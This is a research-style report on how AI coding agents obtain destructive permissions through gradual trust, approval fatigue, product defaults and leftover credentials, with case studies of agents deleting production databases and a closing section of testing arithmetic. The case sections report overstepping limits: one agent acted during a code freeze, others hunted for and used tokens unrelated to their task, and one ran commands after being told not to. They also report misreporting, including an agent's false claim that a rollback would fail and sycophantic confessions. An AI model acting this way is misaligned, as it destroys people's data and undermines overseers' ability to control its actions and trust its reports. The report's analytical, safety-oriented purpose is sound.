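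One terrible experience can also have the opposite effect and put someone off for years. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more carefully after a serious crash, although their risky driving increased again in the third month. They also report that people give more weight to a warning when it comes before a run of safe experiences than after. The storage team will probably pay more attention to a measured failure rate if it sees the figure before the quiet month begins.

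### Near misses

Luck can make a failure look like a success. Suppose an agent sends a command to delete the customer database, but the request times out and the morning log shows no lost data. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, call this a near miss, an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even though the calculated risk hasn't fallen. In one of their experiments, all participants read the same failure data, and those who also read about near misses made riskier decisions.

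Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. So it may matter whether the storage team logs the timed-out command as "no data lost" or as "customer database saved by a network fault".

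How the team classifies the near miss also affects the failure rate it should expect. Suppose the time-out happened during one of 20 runs and the other 19 were faultless. Starting from a uniform prior, the team should expect the agent to fail on 4.5% of future runs if it counts all 20 as successes, or 9.1% if it counts the near miss as a failure.

### From buttons and simulators to agents

People can use an agent many times without seeing a rare failure, just as participants in these experiments could press a button many times without seeing one. If anything, the problem is worse for agents, because the experiments showed every outcome on a screen immediately, while a team may not discover a bad deletion until the annual audit.

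The psychological findings are harder to apply to agents. The odds are the same on every click of a button, and an alarm performs only one task, so its operators soon learn what a failure looks like. An agent may clear test volumes on Monday and move a database on Tuesday, and success at the first task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the second. People should therefore infer less from an agent's clean record than from a button's. These experiments can't show whether they do, though Biswas and colleagues found that people carry some trust from one task to another.

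The stakes in these experiments were also much lower. The 32-point loss in the 2004 experiment was worth 64 cents, and nobody in the driving simulator could get hurt. As with the trivia experiments, engineers looking after real data might be more careful than the participants, or less careful after a few hundred requests for approval.

The experiments with changing reliability are the closest match to a company replacing the model inside an agent every few months. In those experiments the aid changed gradually and unannounced, while a new model usually has a name and a release date. A team could take the release as a signal to start the agent's track record again from zero. Ebinger and colleagues told their drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but they didn't test how much trust carried over from one version to the next. If trust tends to stay where it started,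 as Holland and Neyedli found, a team is likely to judge the new model by the old one's record. The new model may also start with all of the old one's permissions unless somebody removes them.

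## How agents are given destructive permissions in practice

The agent may get destructive access before the storage team meets to decide whether to grant it. The team expects to make that decision after a good demonstration or a month without incidents. By then, an engineer may have clicked "don't ask again" on one of the agent's requests, or an update may have changed the agent's default settings.

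An agent can get destructive access in at least five ways. Someone may see it succeed and deliberately let it delete things unattended. People may gradually relax their controls as the agent keeps doing well. They may approve its requests out of habit. The agent's maker, or a company administrator, may choose a default that lets it act without asking. Or the agent may inherit a credential that someone created for another purpose. Only the first matches the common picture of a team that watches an impressive demonstration and concludes too much from it.

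### More experience, fewer approvals

The best evidence that users come to trust agents gradually is a usage study Anthropic published in February 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as steadily growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just have been configuring the program to their preferences.

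Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with preventing damage. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also a poor defence against deletion, because the storage agent can delete a volume before anyone has time to interrupt.

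The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release if autonomy had depended only on what the models could do.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with its own data.

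METR's estimate is of the length of tasks that agents complete with a 50% success rate, which is far too low for deleting live volumes. Even if the overhang is real, it is a reason to give agents longer jobs, not destructive access. People could also be too cautious on average while some of them give agents far too much access.

The smooth curves are more consistent with the idea that impressive demonstrations persuade users to grant permissions than they seem. If every user switched to auto-approve the morning after one spectacular success, but those successes came on different days, the average across thousands of users would still rise gradually.

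Few people may have changed their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the program before their 750th session and nobody else leaves, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting. Some selection of this kind is likely, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

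Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The data come from one company's models and largely from software work. A model classified the actions, and it couldn't distinguish live systems from tests. The estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from the model's classifications of nearly a million tool calls, each examined in isolation. The estimate also counts only what agents did, so an agent that has access to every storage volume but only lists them adds nothing to the 0.8%. An auto-approved session isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may run in a folder with nothing worth losing.

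### Approving by habit

People can also stop checking an agent without trusting it more. On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, they were approving 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved only 61% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. Anthropic suspects that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

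The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if those 97 were harmless and useful. Plans are also easier to reject, because rejecting one may only mean asking for a better one. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to slip in a request they should refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

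Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, because each one saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The automated reviewer that replaces the user in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

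If the storage team caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, its approval would offer little protection. An agent that attempts one wrong deletion about every five nights would still complete one about every six nights. The team could well catch even fewer, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a request to delete the wrong volume looks much like a request to delete the right one.

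Users can also grant lasting permissions out of habit. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. In June, nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. Such a rule would allow a script that deletes every volume in the account. Anthropic notes in its March post that many users set up these broad rules for convenience. These users may never have realized that they were granting destructive access.

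Reading the approval prompt doesn't always help. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense shell script, with an option to stop asking about that editing command. A user who chooses this option to save time also approves later edits to files they haven't thought about.

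Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, but if about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, about a quarter of accidents would happen in those sessions even if prompts prevented nothing. The comparison is rough, since the reports cover 13 products and the session figure covers one, but it shows why a collection of accidents can't establish how much safer prompts make people.

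### Careful about code, less careful about commands

Some developers who carefully review the code that agents write still approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

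A command can destroy data without leaving a trace in the code, so a developer who checks the finished code can miss the deletion. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes less often approved destructive commands without close review, so some reviewing habits may carry over to commands.

Seventy percent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more of these quick approvals than other developers, for six of the seven kinds of action.

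How much autonomy an agent received depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Consistent differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the survey, while average differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and it includes differences in how much autonomy the same developer gave agents for different activities. The storage agent's permissions might therefore depend a good deal on which engineer sets it up.

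These are developers' self-reports, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise suspicious.

### What people say about deletion

When asked directly, most software practitioners say they are wary of letting an agent delete files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant it other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion.

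In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were also more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. Limits on possible damage influenced more people. A controlled or isolated environment made 82.2% of respondents more willing to grant permission, and a clear boundary on what the agent could reach did the same for 81.3%.

The survey found evidence of both gradual trust and habit. Asked what affects how closely they watch an agent, 31.8% said they watch less after it has performed reliably several times. Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike. Another described skipping review when something was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't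 treat repeated approval as evidence of what users want, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The survey relied on volunteers to describe their own behavior, and people who have stopped paying attention may not realize it.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents and likewise found that the oversight people want changes over time. The engineers were also frustrated by having to work out how much autonomy to allow.

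Developers can be cautious about deletion and still use the permissive settings that Anthropic found. A developer can refuse every request to delete a file but keep a rule that lets any Python script run. The agent can then delete files through a script without asking for permission.

Students felt much the same about sending email. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated after each one how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for emailing a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The lowest score was for checking which version of a graded assignment to submit, although the researchers had classed that task as having the highest stakes.

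Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to confirm an action when it is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. But they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once. In the assignment task, the agent only gave advice, which the student could still check. In the email task, the agent sent the message without showing it to the students, who rated the task afterward. Even a student who had told the agent to send the email thought it should have stopped for a review first. Deleting an old volume is irreversible but usually invisible to outsiders, so the study doesn't show how strongly people would want to confirm the deletion.

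### Deciding in advance

If people approve too much when they are busy, setting rules beforehand seems sensible. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet.

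One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. A third group dealt only with actions that an automated filter passed to it.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who judged every action blocked about 60%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

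The rules had so little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. The permanent deletion went ahead for at least 17 of the 35 people who wrote rules, compared with 12 of the 34 who judged every action. The agent also asked 56 times to do something that a participant had said beforehand it should never do, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

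Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more requests. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel safer. The experiment was also a simulation in which nobody could lose real money or data, and its four categories were broad. Someone who wants an agent to delete spam but not timesheets has good reason to choose "ask" for all deletions.

People who judged every action still refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But Yan's prompts were much easier to judge, because there were only 18 of them, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Developers may have to spot one bad command among dozens of harmless ones, and even an expert can misread a command.

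### Permissions that nobody decided to give

Changing a default setting can widen an agent's permissions even when its user trusts it no more than before. In February, users had to change a setting before Claude Code would run without asking permission. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode in both the terminal and VS Code, a popular code editor. Measurements of auto-approve use before and after the change could therefore show a sharp rise unrelated to trust.

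An administrator can turn on auto mode for a whole company. Garner Health, for example, made it the default for all 550 employees. Auto mode still blocks some destructive actions, so making it the default doesn't give agents unlimited destructive access.

Defaults also vary between products. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three (Codex, OpenCode and Cursor) could change any file in the project folder without asking, while the other three asked first. Two developers with the same opinion of AI could therefore give their agents different permissions by choosing different products.

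Credentials are harder to notice. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent on a developer's machine normally runs with the developer's privileges, so if the developer can open a file containing a key to the live account, the agent usually can too. Anthropic's March post describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, started searching settings and configuration files for other tokens it could use. The agent was trying to finish its task, and nobody had told it that those tokens were for something else.

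Only 53% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they restricted what their agents could access, and 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did. None of these studies counted how many agents can reach a credential that permits destructive actions. A questionnaire couldn't measure this, because people can't report keys they have forgotten. Researchers would have to inspect the machines and test what each key can do.

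### Which route each study supports

| Route to destructive access | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate grant after a success | Indirect: in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% grant permissions more readily when experience or reputation gives them trust | Whether a single success is enough, and whether it affects deletion |
| Gradual trust | Anthropic's usage study; people who told Salerno and colleagues that they watch a reliable agent less | How much individual users change, and how often they extend their trust to destructive actions |
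| Habit | Anthropic's test with planted commands; surveys by Wu and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues | How carefully people review commands on systems they care about |
| Product default | Anthropic's documentation; the comparison of products by Zhong and colleagues | How many people would have chosen the same setting themselves |
| Inherited credential | Anthropic's account of an agent searching for tokens; the analysis of user privileges by Zhong and colleagues | How many agents can reach such a credential |

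Pochampally and colleagues found that people want to keep control of at least one kind of irreversible action, which makes them less likely to deliberately grant such permissions without much thought. Yan found that people often give up that control when the agent asks, though 18 prompts are probably too few to attribute this to habit. These experiments don't establish how agents get destructive permissions in practice.

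The evidence is weakest for people deliberately granting destructive permissions after one impressive success. None of these researchers observed anyone doing this, perhaps partly because it is hard to observe. Usage logs record that someone changed a setting but not what they had just seen. The 57.0% in the survey by Salerno and colleagues combines personal experience with reputation, so it would include both someone who trusts an agent because of a famous demonstration and someone who has used it every day for a year.

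A demonstration could also matter earlier, by persuading a team to install an agent. The default settings and the keys already on the machine could then give the agent destructive access without any further decision by the team. The team could later truthfully tell a researcher that the demonstration had not led it to let the agent delete live data.

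## Cases in which agents destroyed data

People who have lost data to an agent sometimes explain afterwards what they were thinking when it got destructive access, which usage logs can't show. Three cases are documented well enough to compare what the agent was doing, how it reached the data, why its owner trusted it, and how the data was recovered.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who founded a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit agent that builds applications from descriptions in ordinary language. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to the live system.

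The agent seems to have had access to live data because of the way Replit had built its product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit then introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback feature, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin may therefore never have made a separate decision to give the agent that access.

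The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. He later said that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Fortune doesn't report why Lemkin used the agent on a live database, or whether it had impressed him before. He was running an experiment, which doesn't require much trust. He posted about it on social media during the experiment, so his posts from before the deletion are the most likely place to find evidence of an earlier success.

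### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS. He described what happened next in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Terraform keeps a record of everything it manages, called a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" removes everything in that record. The loss took five steps:

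1. Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep them separate, and he overruled it.
2. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and started to create all of it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent partway.
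3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive.
4. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, so the record now described the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent suggested "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to remove the duplicates, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the database's automatic snapshots.

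In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. That explains how Terraform began creating about a hundred resources while he was still wondering why there were more than five or six. But a prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because he saw the agent's suggestion and agreed with it.

Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform commands. He didn't mention any earlier success that had led him to do so. In the interview he said that agents save a lot of time, and that his remaining problem was overconfidence in his own Terraform skills, which he teaches. He had rejected the agent's advice about an hour earlier, so he wasn't simply deferring to it.

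A better estimate of how reliably the agent ran commands would not have helped him either, because the final command worked as designed but on the wrong record. A more careful agent might have noticed that the record had changed.

To get help quickly, Grigorev bought a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. The support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows.

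He then moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A nightly job now restores the latest backup and checks that it is readable. Grigorev's post also describes taking away the agent's permission to execute Terraform commands or write files, which contradicts Chandler's (2026) claim in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that none of the measures involved changes to the agent. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

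### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion of its production database, mentioned earlier, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume on Railway. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

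Reports disagree about when the deletion happened and how much PocketOS lost, but statements from Crane and Railway settle most of the disagreement. The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and described 23 April as the day before it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after Crane's post.

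In that post, Crane wrote that he had restored the newest backup he could recover, which was three months old, and was rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and both men say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation, dated the day after, 27 April, though this may just reflect a different time zone. The three-month gap therefore lasted about two days.

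The original account of the PocketOS incident continued to circulate after it was corrected. On 4 May Chandler still reported that PocketOS had recovered by using the three-month-old backup, although the same article quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. The OECD's AI-generated database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. It also lists real estate as an affected industry, presumably because PocketOS serves "rental" businesses. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Railway API*, has the right date and mentions the recovery.

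The deletion did harm even with a full recovery. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the records.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so each was "effectively root", able to do anything. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that its product hadn't made the choice obvious. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. According to Crane, nobody had granted the agent that token, and PocketOS would never have stored it if the company had known what the token could do.

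Crane said he trusted the agent because he had paid for the most capable model, written safety rules for the project, and used a tool whose maker advertised guardrails against destructive commands. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib. He didn't mention any earlier task the agent had done well. He listed earlier failures by Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent ran commands after its user had told it not to run anything, but he didn't say whether he knew about these failures before April.

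Railway's API now delays deletions. Crane called for more safeguards, including confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, but he still planned to use AI every day.

### Three later reports

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the post. Without that post or any logs, outsiders can't check whether Claude Code deleted the files as described.

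The Swedish channel TV4 investigated the loss of the finished edit of its reality series *The Challenge Sverige* and found that a person had made a mistake, a backup had failed, and AI had played no part (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that an agent wiped the edit weeks before the premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

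TV4 has published its conclusion but no logs, so outsiders can't be certain what happened. Still, a named executive reporting an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and the case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) shows how such a story can spread anyway. Its subheading gives TV4's explanation of human error, but the article itself states as fact that an agent deleted the season.

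In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others that Claude had deleted a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus after he asked it to renumber pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

People sometimes agree that an organisation used AI but disagree about whether it caused a failure. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes such a dispute over outages at Amazon. Two news organisations saw internal documents that had cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error. It gave a similar explanation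 for a December outage that occurred after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent make changes. Both explanations could be true, because giving an agent too much access is also an engineering error.

### What had persuaded the owners

| Case | How the agent could reach the data | Reason given for relying on it | Earlier success named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Development and production not kept apart | None reported; it was a test | No |
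| DataTalks.Club | Prompts switched off, and the owner agreed to the command | Time saved; confidence in his own skills | No |
| PocketOS | A token left in an unrelated file | Best available model, written rules, advertised guardrails | No |

The last column is only weak evidence that earlier successes didn't matter, because none of these accounts was written to answer that question. Crane had contacted lawyers and was criticising two suppliers, so he had good reason to emphasise what they had promised. Grigorev had presumably already had many successful sessions when he praised the time that agents save, and gradual trust may have led him to switch off the prompts, though he doesn't say so.

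The three cases show that an agent can get destructive access without anyone being impressed by a demonstration. At PocketOS, the token would have been in the file whatever Crane thought of the agent. A lower opinion might have helped if it had led him to watch the agent more closely or search the machine for keys first.

Reputation may account for some of the influence that people attribute to demonstrations. Crane wrote at length about having used the best model on sale. A model's reputation comes partly from widely shared successes, but also from benchmarks, marketing and price, and he doesn't separate their effects.

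### Copies that survived

Grigorev and Crane both had backups, which appeared to have been deleted along with the data. Both recovered their data from a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed and that wasn't visible in their own accounts. Grigorev's was a snapshot held by AWS. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site as well as the backups that customers set up, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which kind it used for PocketOS. The Replit case may be different, because the agent could have been wrong about the rollback.

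Neither owner had known he could count on the copy, and other Railway customers got different answers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same Railway command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer didn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the public thread ends without a recovery.

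The two cases don't establish that Crane got his data back because he complained publicly. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay in Crane's case came from a support engineer who thought somebody was already working on it, and that Crane resolved it by contacting Cooper directly. The April customer had opened more than one thread, and Railway may have helped that customer in private.

Another customer, docrocket-mad, had deleted the tables inside a live database but left the volume intact. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. According to the accepted answer on Railway's forum, the company had safeguards against the loss of a volume but couldn't reverse a command run inside a database. An agent with a database password could therefore do more lasting damage than the agent at PocketOS did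 with a token that controlled the whole account.

### When an agent explains itself

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and news reports called it a confession. Headlines about other cases also feature apologies, such as *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), about the 48,000 files.

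These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the deletions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. When an angry owner describes a disaster and asks for an explanation, the model is likely to apologize, whether or not the apology describes what produced the command.

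Parts of an agent's explanation for destroying data can be checked, and some are false. The Replit agent said that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and that a rollback wouldn't work, but the rollback did work and Lemkin recovered the data. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is much harder to check, and there is no reason to trust it more than the other two.

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The rule it quoted at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume doesn't involve git. The deletion clearly went against the spirit of the rule, but a reader of the confession could easily think the agent had disobeyed an explicit ban on deleting volumes.

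The command that the agent sent, the permissions on the token and the time of the request are better evidence than the agent's explanation, because they existed before anyone asked for one. Grigorev's account is convincing largely because the swapped state file explains the loss without any claim about what the agent was thinking. An owner could also test a proposed cause by restoring a copy of the system to its state before the mistake and running the agent from there many times. If the owner fixed the login problem in the copy and the agent still deleted the volume just as often, the login problem wouldn't be the explanation. None of the three owners reports trying this.

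### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

People hear about these losses because they were dramatic. Each news story covers one of the worst runs out of millions, so the stories can't show how often agents fail, just as a demonstration chosen as the best of several runs can't show how reliable an agent is.

Suppose the press reports twenty destroyed databases in a year. That is one loss per thousand sessions if agents had destructive access in 20,000 sessions, but one per ten million if they had it in 200 million. The storage team could not tell from the press reports alone which rate is closer to the truth. The true number of losses could also be much higher than twenty, since many owners never make their losses public.

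Chandler cites 698 cases in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found between October 2025 and March 2026. He uses them as part of his evidence that such behaviour is increasing. But if people also used agents more during those months, even a careful count of cases could rise while each session became safer.

The cases can't show that agents are worse than people either, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes people make by hand. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April used the same command as the agent at PocketOS, and their post about it on a support forum got one reply.

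The reported recoveries are also a selected sample. Lemkin, Grigorev, Crane and Baude all got their data back, but that doesn't mean most owners do. Someone who got their data back can tell the story as a useful warning, while someone whose company closed may have less reason to tell it, or may have a lawyer advising against it.

A single case can still disprove a claim that something is impossible, just as one genuine success proves that an agent can do a task. The PocketOS case shows that an agent working in a test environment may be able to reach the live one.

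## What evidence to require before granting destructive access

The storage team still has to decide what evidence to require before letting the agent delete live volumes. The amount depends mainly on how much damage a wrong deletion would do, so the team should estimate that damage before planning any tests.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose each correct deletion saves b dollars, each wrong one costs L dollars, and the agent gets a share f of its deletions wrong. The average gain per deletion is

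(1 − f) × b − f × L

which falls to zero when f = b/(b + L). When a loss is much larger than a saving, this break-even failure rate is almost exactly b/L, the benefit per action divided by the loss per failure.

Suppose a deletion saves $5 and a wrong one costs $200,000 on average, which is plausible for an account where most live volumes hold customers' data. The agent then breaks even if it gets one deletion in 40,000 wrong. By the rule of three, the team would need about 120,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent is at least that good. At 200 deletions a night, the trials would take 600 nights.

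An agent exactly at break-even would pass this standard one time in twenty. A team that cared only about its average profit could require less evidence. Starting from a uniform prior, the agent's expected failure rate would fall to 1 in 40,000 after about 40,000 trials without a failure.

The team can allow one failure if it runs about 190,000 trials in total, or two if it runs about 250,000. It should set the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, it will approve bad agents more often than one time in twenty.

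The agent's benefit should also be measured against the next-best way of doing the job. AWS's automatic rule already deletes volumes that have been detached for 32 days. If that rule would safely save $4 of the $5, the agent adds only $1 per deletion and breaks even at one failure in 200,000 deletions.

### Recovery as a substitute for proof

A backup that the agent can't reach makes a wrong deletion much cheaper. Suppose the team can restore the data for $500 in 99% of cases and loses the full $200,000 in the rest. The average loss is then

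0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,495

A failure rate of one in 499 now breaks even, so about 1,500 trials without a failure are enough. The agent is no more reliable than before, but testing it takes eight nights instead of 600.

| Wrong deletions the backup can restore | Average loss | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
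| 90% | $20,450 | 1 in 4,090 | 12,300 |
| 99% | $2,495 | 1 in 499 | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | $700 | 1 in 140 | 420 |

In the 99% row, $2,000 of the $2,495 comes from the 1% of cases where the restore fails, so the team needs good evidence about its backup as well as its agent. By the rule of three, about 300 restores without a failure would show that the backup fails at most 1% of the time.

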